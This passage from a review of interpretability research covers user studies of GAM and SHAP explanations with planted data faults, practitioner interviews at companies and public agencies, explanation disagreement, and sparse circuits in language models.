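| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

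This was a strict test, since people can use a chart sensibly without knowing how to define its units. But many of the wrong answers reflected a misunderstanding of the chart. People often mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income class. Someone making this mistake might see a positive score for age and conclude that the model predicts a high income, even though the person's education and job could outweigh their age.

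The manipulated charts did make people less confident that the model was reasonable (p < 0.001), and more so with the GAM than with SHAP. So people paid some attention to the charts' content, and the GAM made the oddities a little easier to notice. But those who saw manipulated charts were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice a suspicion, and no less willing to deploy the model. One person with manipulated SHAP charts put together a story about education, marriage and full-time work, and decided that it "makes actual sense".

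About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness for deployment above neutral. This was somewhat reasonable, because the models were right about 90% of the time and a bad decision in a survey would harm nobody. Some participants cited accuracy figures like this as their reason. It is more worrying that such drastic changes to the explanations made no detectable difference to the ratings, though with about 50 people per group the survey could have missed a modest one.

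People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience was only weakly correlated with how reasonable they found the explanations (−0.17) and the model (−0.27). There were exceptions. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years saw no red flags in a manipulated GAM.

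### The same sessions at a bank

For the master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the observed sessions with ten participants recruited at the Dutch bank ING. Five used a GAM and five used SHAP. Baghele worried that data scientists would already know the census data, so she used FICO's credit data instead, with similar faults. Missing values were again replaced with the average, this time 78 months for how long a customer's accounts had been on file.

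| Problem | Technology company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Duplicate categories | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Redundant features | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Debugging from few cases | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

Nearly everyone at the bank noticed the spike. They rated their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85 out of 7. None of them cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it. Several wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the explanations made sense. Whether data scientists can do this depends on how their organization divides the work around a model.

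Bank staff may be more cautious because they are used to checking risk models. Or the credit model may have looked worse, since some complained about its accuracy. The contrast between technology company staff who trusted their tools too much and bank staff who used them too little is also partly due to how the two studies label behavior. A GAM user at the bank called the jump "interesting", wondered why it happened, and then rated both the explanation and their own understanding of it a 7. Baghele classed this as disuse, because the participant noticed a problem and did not pursue it. Kaur and colleagues classed a very similar reaction to age 38 as misuse.

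Samples of ten or eleven people are too small to show how common a behavior is. If the eleven participants were a random sample of data scientists, 4 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 69%. For 9 out of 10, the range is about 55% to nearly 100%. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because all the participants volunteered and each study recruited within a single company. Such samples also can't show which tool is better or whether experience helps.

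Observations like these can show that something happens, and sometimes how. If even one data scientist accepts an absurd spike in a curve, then being able to see the curve doesn't guarantee that an expert will catch the fault. The apartment experiments left open whether people overlook a strange result or notice it and accept it anyway. The recordings show that at least some data scientists notice it and accept it. But people may behave differently when a researcher is watching, and one participant at the bank worried about giving "boring answers". An hour with unfamiliar data is also a poor substitute for a project that would take a data scientist days or weeks.

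### Explanations that weigh evidence

Charts of scores may be hard to use because they look nothing like the explanations people give each other. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) draws five principles from research on human explanation. An explanation should show why the model gave one answer rather than another, and should account for every alternative. It should come in separate steps, use quantities that are easy to understand, and include only the most relevant facts.

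They based their method on the weight of evidence, an old idea in statistics. The weight that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

and it fits into a simple sum:

log odds of h after the evidence = log odds of h before it + woe(h : e)

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has flu, and a fever is twice as likely with flu as without it. The weight of the fever is then log 2. If one patient in ten has flu, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The fever doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Suppose also that, among patients with a fever, chills are three times as likely with flu as without it. Chills then add log 3, and the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The log odds are the sum of one term for the starting odds and one for each symptom.

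When there are many possible answers, the method rules them out in stages. For example, it might first explain why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is this virus and not another. It can also group related features so a doctor does not have to read thousands of separate weights.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they used a tool based on this method. Most could use it to answer questions about a model, but some struggled with the starting odds. This is a serious difficulty, because someone who ignored the starting odds in the flu example might take "twice as likely" to mean odds of 2 to 1, and put the chance of flu after the fever at 67% instead of 18%. Participants often used all the forms of display and asked to be able to switch between them, although the researchers had expected them to prefer one. Even experienced practitioners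 needed a good tutorial.

The principles conflict with each other, much as simplicity and completeness did for the Gamut participants. Accounting for every rejected alternative makes an explanation longer, which makes it hard to include only the most relevant facts. The interviews had no comparison group, so we don't know whether people would understand a model better from explanations that follow these principles than from a GAM or SHAP.

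### Less time and worse answers

Kaur had meanwhile begun to look for the reasons people misuse these tools. In *Sensible AI* (2022), Kaur, Adar and colleagues argued that designers should start from how people make sense of things. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues then tested one explanation, bounded rationality, in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). This is the idea that people have limited time, information and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough. Someone ordering food, for example, does not compare every dish on the app. Settling this way usually works well, but a clear chart may make a wrong answer seem good enough.

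The researchers recruited 119 practitioners online, with an average of more than three years' experience, and preregistered their hypotheses. Everyone worked with the census data, again with the spike at age 38 and the redundant education features. Participants were assigned to five groups. One group had a boosted-tree model and no interpretability tool. Two had charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP applied to boosted trees. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard for the GAM and Google's What-If Tool for the boosted trees, which let users change a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

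Participants answered five multiple-choice questions. In one, they had to work out from a chart of a person's features whether the model predicted a high income, and why. The model did predict a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option was based on the large negative bar for the starting value, which was easy to spot. Another was that the person had never married, which fits a common assumption about income.

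| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Interactive, GAM | Interactive, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

People without a tool took four to six times as long and gave significantly more correct answers than any other group. The other groups' scores are even worse than they look because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would produce 40%. The SHAP group gave 53 correct answers, 48 plausible wrong ones and 24 implausible ones, close to the 50, 50 and 25 that guessing would have produced. The GAM group chose implausible answers only half as often as guessing would, but it chose plausible wrong ones 55 times out of 120.

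The GAM had no significant advantage over SHAP on any of these measures, unlike in the earlier survey. The tasks may explain the difference. In the survey, people had to read information off a chart, such as which feature was third most important. The newer questions required them to reason from the chart, and included tempting mistakes. A readable model may help people more with reading a chart than with reasoning from it.

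The group without a tool could produce its own explanations, so its better results don't show that data scientists do better with none. The researchers supplied code for ranking the features and a link to software for explaining single predictions, and the hint for the question about the person's income included a chart. These participants wrote more code and read more documentation than the others. Hints alone probably don't explain their better results, because people with interactive tools used just as many hints and did no better. Having to work out an explanation may have made people think about it, much as pricing an apartment before seeing the model's estimate may have helped lay participants notice a strange layout. Some less patient people may also have dropped out of the hardest condition, though the researchers offered hints to reduce that risk.

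Interactivity did not help as Kaur and colleagues had predicted. Participants found the interactive tools hard to use, and one complained of too many colors, words and toggles. The people who tried Gamut had liked its interactive features so much that they could not imagine answering the questions without them. But Gamut was built around one kind of model and had three views, and Hohman and colleagues did not check whether people reasoned better with it than without it. In the newer experiment, correct answers tended to go with less confidence, more skepticism and lower ratings of usability. How easy a tool feels to use may therefore be a poor guide to whether people understand the model.

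### Experts and novices

More experience with machine learning did not protect people in the 2024 experiment. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at expertise by watching 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on data about Titanic passengers. Participants thought aloud, wrote code if they wanted to, and then answered ten questions.

The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, but the gap is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't evidence that either group is better. Both groups were very confident, at about 6 out of 7. Novices went through the SHAP charts thoroughly and used them to guide their exploration, which made them open to new ideas but at risk of relying on the tool too much. Experts started from the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses, and looked only at the relevant charts, which made them more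 critical but also more rigid. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices' thoroughness helped them remember the charts when answering the questions. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were early in their careers.

Real data scientists were hard to find. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. The 2020 survey and the 2024 experiment had also recruited partly or wholly through public channels and relied on participants' own ratings of their experience. Generative AI was less of a problem then, but some participants may have known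 less about machine learning than they said.

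## Interviews and surveys about interpretability at work

Researchers have asked practitioners to describe the parts of their job that a data scientist doesn't do in an hour with someone else's model, such as choosing its features, persuading a manager to use it and justifying its predictions to a customer. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people from 20 companies for about 52 minutes each. The interviewees worked in fields such as banking, health care, transportation and social media, and 17 of them were data scientists or machine learning engineers.

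### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues describe three roles that people play in relation to a model, and one person can have several. Model builders design, train and test it. Model breakers know enough about the subject to find its faults, though they may know little about machine learning. They include product managers who know what the business needs, auditors who check that the model is legal, and domain experts such as doctors. Model consumers use the predictions to make decisions.

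These people can want different things from the same model. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan. An auditor needs to know whether the decision was legal. The bank's representative has to give the customer a reason, and would also like to know what could get the loan approved, because representatives want to grant more loans. A formula with two terms might satisfy the auditor but be no help to the representative if the customer can't change either factor.

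Interpretability mattered to the interviewees when they planned a model, when they built and tested it, and after they deployed it. Problems after deployment were often hard to trace because the cause could be in the data or the surrounding software. For example, an estate agent could understand every term of a two-feature formula and still not notice that one office had started entering floor areas in square feet.

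### Choosing features before there is a model

One lead data scientist called choosing and preparing features the first step toward an interpretable model, "even though we don't have any model yet". Several others thought about how adding, dropping or combining features would affect both people's understanding and the model's performance. At the start of a project, one practitioner in finance asked business staff to describe in their own words what drove the outcome, then went through the available variables with them. At a major bank, model builders and auditors wrote a document that explained each feature and why using it would not break the law.

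This work is mostly about what Lipton calls decomposability, which is whether each part of a model has a meaning. Counting features doesn't measure this. For example, the logarithm of a home's area relative to its neighbors' is a single feature, but the estate agent's colleagues probably wouldn't suggest it.

Audiences also influenced how much information builders showed. A data scientist in health care said doctors told the team, "these are the five things you always look at", and wanted those five shown with every prediction. A ranking of 200 features would have been useless to them, and even the top ten were not much help if doctors couldn't act on them. The doctors chose their short list by what they used in their work, and the five most predictive features might have been different. None of the interviewees quoted by Hong and colleagues describes adding a feature to a model only to please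 an audience. In this case, the team could change what it displayed without changing the model.

The head of machine learning at an internet company had another way to satisfy an audience, which was to use shape constraints. These force a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. If a model scores applicants to a law school, for example, her team can guarantee that a higher grade average never lowers anyone's score. People can rely on that guarantee without understanding the rest of the model, which may be large. But the guarantee only helps if it matches what people expect. The managers in the bicycle-rental study mostly disliked models that forced demand to move in one direction as the wind got stronger.

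Some interviewees did feel pressure to avoid black boxes. The data scientist who worked with the doctors doubted that hospital staff would ever use a model that nobody had explained to them, and another interviewee said that colleagues were still "scared" of such models. A data scientist in finance found that this pressure eased over time. He had spent years giving auditors and lawyers the plots and information they needed to explain his models to their own superiors, and as they came to trust his work, they gave him more freedom to choose which types of model to use.

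Hong and colleagues conclude that people in an organization negotiate interpretability with each other, and that it isn't a fixed property of a model. One engineer described it as "communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". But a design manager worried that when enough colleagues say an AI system can be trusted, others go along and build on the system without checking.

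### Cases, features and rival models

The interviewees examined a model in three ways while building it. They looked at individual cases, often by agreeing with domain experts on test cases where they knew how the model should behave, and by searching for unusual cases where it might go wrong. They looked at features, usually by ranking them by importance and asking whether the order was plausible. They also compared models, for instance ones with different features or settings, or a new version with an older one.

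One consultant found the top of a feature ranking the least informative part because the most important features were usually obvious. At the fifth or sixth feature, he began to find things that were new to the client and that the business might be able to influence. A model with only three features would be easier to read, but it would have left these out.

Comparing models was among the most common tasks, but the interviewees had few tools and no established method for it. Using small models doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because two short formulas can be equally accurate but rely on different features, as the FICO models did. Someone who understands both still has to decide which one to use.

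### Simpler models in tax agencies and police forces

The interviews left out government, but Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) had already looked for similar problems there in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*. In late 2016 they interviewed 27 people who built, managed or bought models for public bodies in five countries. The models helped with work such as detecting tax fraud, planning police patrols and protecting children.

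Analysts at two tax agencies said they could build neural networks or support vector machines, but often decided not to because they had to explain their systems to colleagues. One said colleagues were more supportive when they could see a system's logic. Many of the systems the agencies used were logistic regressions or random forests.

Some of the interviewees cared more about which variables went into a model than about what type of model it was. A contractor built a random forest, a type of model that Breiman gave an F for interpretability, to score gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime for a city's police. The contractor started with 18,000 variables and narrowed them down in stages to eight, "because it's important to see how it works". The contractor and the police had agreed on a target accuracy of about 75%, which the contractor thought kept them from giving up transparency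 for more accuracy.

The police could see all eight variables, but they couldn't follow how a forest combined them. The list of variables would be enough to check whether the score used ethnicity, but not to work out why one person scored higher than another.

Audiences could also give analysts a reason to make a model larger. The analytics lead at one tax agency found that clients tended to "lose faith" in a model that lacked their preferred signs of risk, even before they looked at its results. Veale and colleagues don't report that the agency added features for this reason. But these clients, like the medical experts who rejected a decision tree's rules as too short, would not have found the smallest accurate model the most convincing.

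The same analytics lead valued models whose decisions the agency could explain to taxpayers and tribunals, but hid the details from the agency's own auditors. The auditors learned what the model was designed to identify, such as businesses likely to go bankrupt within six months, and which businesses it covered, but not which signs of risk had raised a particular business's score. The lead withheld those signs in case the auditors started using them to guide investigations instead of the model's output. A simple model would make this problem worse, because the auditors could memorize it.

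An easily understood measure of a model can also mislead. A police analyst predicting the locations of car accidents had 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash, so a model that never predicted a crash would be almost 100% accurate. The accuracy figure impressed senior managers, but only 20% of the crashes that the analyst's model predicted happened. The analyst thought people understood a one-in-five chance of an accident much better than the accuracy figure.

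These interviews are good evidence that some agencies chose simpler models for the sake of colleagues. They don't show how much accuracy the agencies lost, or whether the colleagues understood the models.

### Small trees at Meta

Researchers at Meta found that even a small decision tree can be unclear to some of its intended readers. Meta runs experiments that show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, then uses a black-box model to predict which version would work best for each person. In *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2022) built a system that explains these predictions with a small tree. Each path through the tree describes a group of users, such as those with more than 10 clicks and more than 100 views in the past week, and ends with the predicted effect of the new version on that group.

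The same groups can also appear as a row of bars, each labeled with the conditions that define its group. The researchers interviewed six potential users of the system from different product teams, including data scientists, engineers, project managers and marketers. All six preferred either display to raw text. The marketers and project managers preferred the bars to the tree because they did not immediately see how to read a tree.

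Since both displays describe the same groups, the number of groups can't explain this preference. To read a tree, people have to know that each user follows one path from the top, which is easy to learn but not obvious to everyone. Six people are far too few to show how common this difficulty is, and the researchers asked which display people preferred without testing whether they read the displays correctly. The interviewers were also developing the system, so people may have been more polite about it.

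Meta's product teams also had reasons for choosing simple models that were unrelated to whether people could understand them. They could use either the black-box model or a short set of rules to decide what each user would see. The rules were easy to maintain as a few if-else statements, and they suited apps that had to start quickly. The black box took more resources but could keep adjusting as users changed. An engineer who prefers the rules may therefore call them interpretable when their main attraction is that they take fewer resources to run.

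In one project, explanations also helped a team find a real fault. The team planned to use a black-box model to choose between three ways of logging in, and reviewed it with the small trees before launch. They found that the experiment had been recording one feature incorrectly. The team knew the product and was about to use the model, whereas the data scientists who missed planted faults were looking at unfamiliar data.

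### When explanations disagree

Different post-hoc methods can give practitioners different explanations of the same prediction, a problem that glassbox models seem to avoid. One data scientist whom Hong and colleagues interviewed called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed. SHAP was more consistent, but he still did not think it was good enough.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who regularly used methods for explaining model predictions. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To compare methods, the data scientists looked at whether they picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. Few compared the raw scores, which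 mean different things in different methods.

The researchers turned these criteria into measures. For example, feature agreement is

(number of features in both top-k lists) / k

where k is the length of the lists. Suppose LIME ranks area, age and district as the three most important features for a home's price, and SHAP ranks area, district and garden. Two of the three features are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position on both lists, is 1/3, because only area is.

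Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on real data. On two data sets, one about defendants and one about borrowers, the methods' explanations differed at least as much for a neural network as for a logistic regression. They also differed more on the data set with 20 features than on the one with seven. These results give some support to simpler models, but the explanations still differed for the logistic regression.

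Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the estate agent's linear formula, age has a weight of −1,000. A method that measures how the prediction changes as a feature increases will give age a score of −1,000 for every home. If the average home is 40 years old, SHAP gives age a credit of −1,000 × (20 − 40), or +20,000, for the agent's 20-year-old home. The first score shows how another year would change the predicted price, and the second compares this home with the average. Even with only two features in the model, a practitioner has to know which question they are asking before choosing a method.

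Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations of a neural network to see how they chose between them. When the explanations disagreed, people often declined to choose. Those who did choose picked a version of SHAP 67% of the time and one of the gradient-based methods only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that the explanation fit their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data.

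Choosing the explanation that fits one's intuition is risky if the goal is to find where a model departs from what people expect. If one method had shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia and another had not, a doctor who chose by intuition would have discarded the warning.

Nineteen of the participants also answered questions about their own work, and 14 of them had encountered such disagreements. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favorite method or whichever was easiest to implement. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and one wrote that there was "no clear answer to me". Only two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this is 12 of 14 people, too few for the percentage to be precise.

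### A survey of people who use interpretable models

Someone who uses only glassbox models should have less trouble checking explanations, because the model is its own explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Rudin and Wortman Vaughan were among the co-authors. Eighteen respondents had used an inherently interpretable model, nine of them without any post-hoc method and nine alongside one. The survey compares the nine who used only interpretable models with the 34 who used post-hoc methods:

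| Answer | Only interpretable models (9 people) | Post-hoc methods (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The method helped significantly | 7 (78%) | 15 (44%) |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 6 (67%) | 10 (29%) |
| Meant the explanations for experts outside machine learning | 7 (78%) | 17 (50%) |
| Checked correctness with a quantitative measure | 0 | 12 (35%) |
| Conducted a user study | 3 (33%) | 4 (12%) |
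| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 3 (33%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users | 3 (33%) | 15 (44%) |

The people who used only interpretable models were more satisfied, and the other two also said the method had helped moderately. But the group had only nine people, so the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.13). They were also more experienced, since all of them had worked in machine learning for at least three years, while about a quarter of the others had not. The table doesn't compare everyone who used an interpretable model with everyone who didn't, because the nine people who used both kinds of method count only in the second column.

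Nobody in the interpretable group used a quantitative measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is because there was no separate explanation to compare with the model. Some of the nine seem to have taken the question about correctness to mean whether the model was useful to domain experts. Three of the nine did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and three had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users. A readable model may remove the need to check whether an explanation matches it, but these answers suggest that people can still find the model hard to explain.

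Among those who used post-hoc methods, more chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because of the research behind it. About 76% said the method had helped significantly or moderately. In contrast, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* that 73% of their 15 interviewees were not very satisfied with the methods they used. These interviewees worked with text models, which may be harder to explain. The questions also differed, and a method can help with a project without satisfying its user. The interviewees named simplicity and faithfulness to the model as the main requirements for a useful explanation, but a simple explanation need not come from a simple model.

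### What practitioners say and what they do

None of these samples can show how common a problem is among practitioners in general. Hong and colleagues started with people they knew, and invited those who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate their results. Someone who had deployed a black-box model without anyone asking about it would probably not have taken part. Krishna and colleagues interviewed only people who already used post-hoc methods. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15. Two thirds of the respondents to the 2026 survey worked at universities. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

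People also can't report a problem they never noticed. Of the five participants who told Krishna and colleagues that they didn't encounter conflicting explanations at work, three said they had not really paid attention to the issue. Veale and colleagues relied on notes instead of recordings because officials often aren't allowed to speak on tape. Their interviewees worked on politically sensitive projects, so they also had reason to be careful about what they said.

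Most interviewees were builders describing what other people wanted. One of the exceptions, a doctor who also built models, had been reluctant to show explanations to health workers in case they mistook correlations for causes. He changed his mind because he came to believe doctors know that a symptom isn't the cause of a disease. He may be right about doctors, but this was only his impression. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, lay people who read models of disease risk often drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support.

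Practitioners' accounts of how carefully they check models also conflict with what researchers have seen. The interviewees said they looked for implausible features and tested unusual cases, yet most of the technology company's data scientists accepted a model that linked being 38 to a high income. Using several methods would not have helped, because each would have explained the same faulty model. But the observed data scientists worked alone for about an hour, while the interviewees described meeting domain experts repeatedly during projects, about every three weeks for one health care team. A colleague who knew the data might well have questioned the spike at age 38.

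The conflict over trust is harder to resolve. Tax analysts believed colleagues would accept a model more readily if they could see its logic, and several people Hong and colleagues interviewed agreed. But showing people a simple model's weights did not consistently make them follow its predictions more closely in the apartment experiments, and decision makers at a fashion company were more likely to follow a model they could not interpret. The analysts may have been wrong about their colleagues, or managers may want to see how a model works before they approve it, even if the staff who use it every day pay little attention to its workings. Researchers could test this by offering the same managers a simple model and an equally accurate black box, then recording which they approve and how their staff use it.

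## Simplicity as a measure for neural networks and for AI readers

No short formula can replace a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one word or symbol after another. To understand such a network, researchers usually look for a circuit, the subset of its parts responsible for one behavior, and they often treat a small or sparse circuit as interpretable. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, defends ordinary neurons as a unit of analysis by showing that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of the units researchers had built to replace them. AI agents based on language models now also fit models to data and interpret the results, so some researchers have started to measure which models an agent can read.

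### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly every weight is non-zero, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Working at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Their models are transformers, the standard design for language models, which use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones.

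After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They allowed fewer non-zero weights as training went on, until the sparsest models had about one in 1,000. Tibshirani's lasso also produces zero weights, but the researchers set the number of non-zero weights directly.

The models were trained on Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, a program searches for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task well when every other part is frozen at its average value. The researchers measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the non-zero weights that connect its parts. They averaged the sizes with a geometric mean so that one huge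 circuit wouldn't dominate the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. At the end of the string, attention copies the second neuron's value from the position where the first neuron responded.

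Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake from how a model works is better evidence of understanding than a count of edges. The three-bathroom apartment was designed around the same kind of prediction about a linear model.

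These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. For a network of a given total size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

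They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To see whether people could understand the circuits, they worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. They had built the models themselves, and they chose these three circuits because they looked simple. For the other 17 tasks, the evidence is the number of edges in the circuit.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

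A circuit can explain a network only if it behaves like the network, including on inputs that the researchers did not use to find it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks simplified in other ways meet this condition. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "([]{})", in which each closing bracket has to match the right opening one. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than they had seen in training.

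The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine where attention goes, keeping only the few combinations that varied most. With four combinations, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, which the original handled well, its predictions often differed, so someone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which forced attention onto a single bracket, did slightly better than the original on deep nesting and would have led them to overestimate it.

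The problem also appeared in larger networks trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one attention component, simplification reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of a network at a time, so they could not say what happens when someone simplifies a whole circuit.

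One likely reason for these failures is that the numbers that vary most are not always the ones that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest components of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

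### Small circuits that misrepresent the network

Circuits from weight-sparse models can fail in much the same way. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and largely confirmed that their circuits are smaller. In one task, the model is given the start of a sentence, such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and must continue it with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Every sentence Drori used to find the circuit had one man and one woman, so matching the gender of the first name works as well as choosing the opposite gender to the second.

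If both names are male, only the first rule gives the right answer. The full model was right about 81% of the time when the names had the same gender, so it must have relied on something like the first rule. Drori ran the circuit search 100 times from different random starting points. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, which suggests that they used the second rule. Someone could therefore understand one of these circuits completely and still be mistaken about how the full model works.

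The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for choosing between "he" and "she". Drori attributes this to the search method, not sparse training. It may be partly because Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

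The size of a circuit also depends on what researchers count. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover some of its accuracy. The new circuits for recognizing particular classes, such as alligators, had about a third or a ninth as many weights as the original ones, but only because Zhang had removed weights throughout the network. They used slightly more of the network's nodes, 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points above the original average of 15%. The 16-fold reduction at OpenAI is also a count of weights, but those models became sparse as they learned, so Zhang's result may not apply to them.

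A test of single weights provides better evidence for sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as words about speaking. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

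About 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had short descriptions that reliably passed the check, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The comparison is fairly convincing because one of the dense models had the same design and training data as one of the sparse models. Still, most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no short description that worked. One program also wrote the descriptions and another checked them, so no person had to understand them.

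### Eighteen students and a simplified analysis

Eidt and Feldhus (2026) did test people in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. ELIA is a web application that shows three analyses of a seven-billion-parameter language model: a heat map of which input words influenced the output, a three-dimensional plot that places the user's prompt among different types of task, and a graph of a circuit. A second AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

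Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Those new to language models got 95% right, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which is not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA lowered the barriers for beginners. But with 18 people, a true correlation between about −0.2 and 0.7 would fit the data. Nearly all the answers were correct, and nobody answered the questions without ELIA's explanations, so the questions may have been easy.

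Showing less at once seemed to help. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed students, but they called the three-dimensional plot and a tool for exploring small parts of the circuit "very clear". However, the plot reduces the model's internal state to the three combinations that vary most, much like the simplifications that Friedman and colleagues found unreliable. ELIA checks its written explanations against the data behind the charts, and 87% to 100% of the claims passed, depending on the analysis. This check can't detect whether a chart misrepresents the model.

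The circuit graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's internal signals with few active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small artificial example that such a network can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that behaves the same way. Eidt and Feldhus found that removing the features in their graphs affected the model's output far more than removing random ones, so the features matter, but the graph could still misrepresent how they work together.

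### Scoring a model by what a language model can answer

An AI agent analyzing data may fit a model, read the printed result and write a conclusion from it. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing interpretable models suit people better than agents, partly because these models often depend on charts. It therefore introduces a score for how well an agent can read a model.

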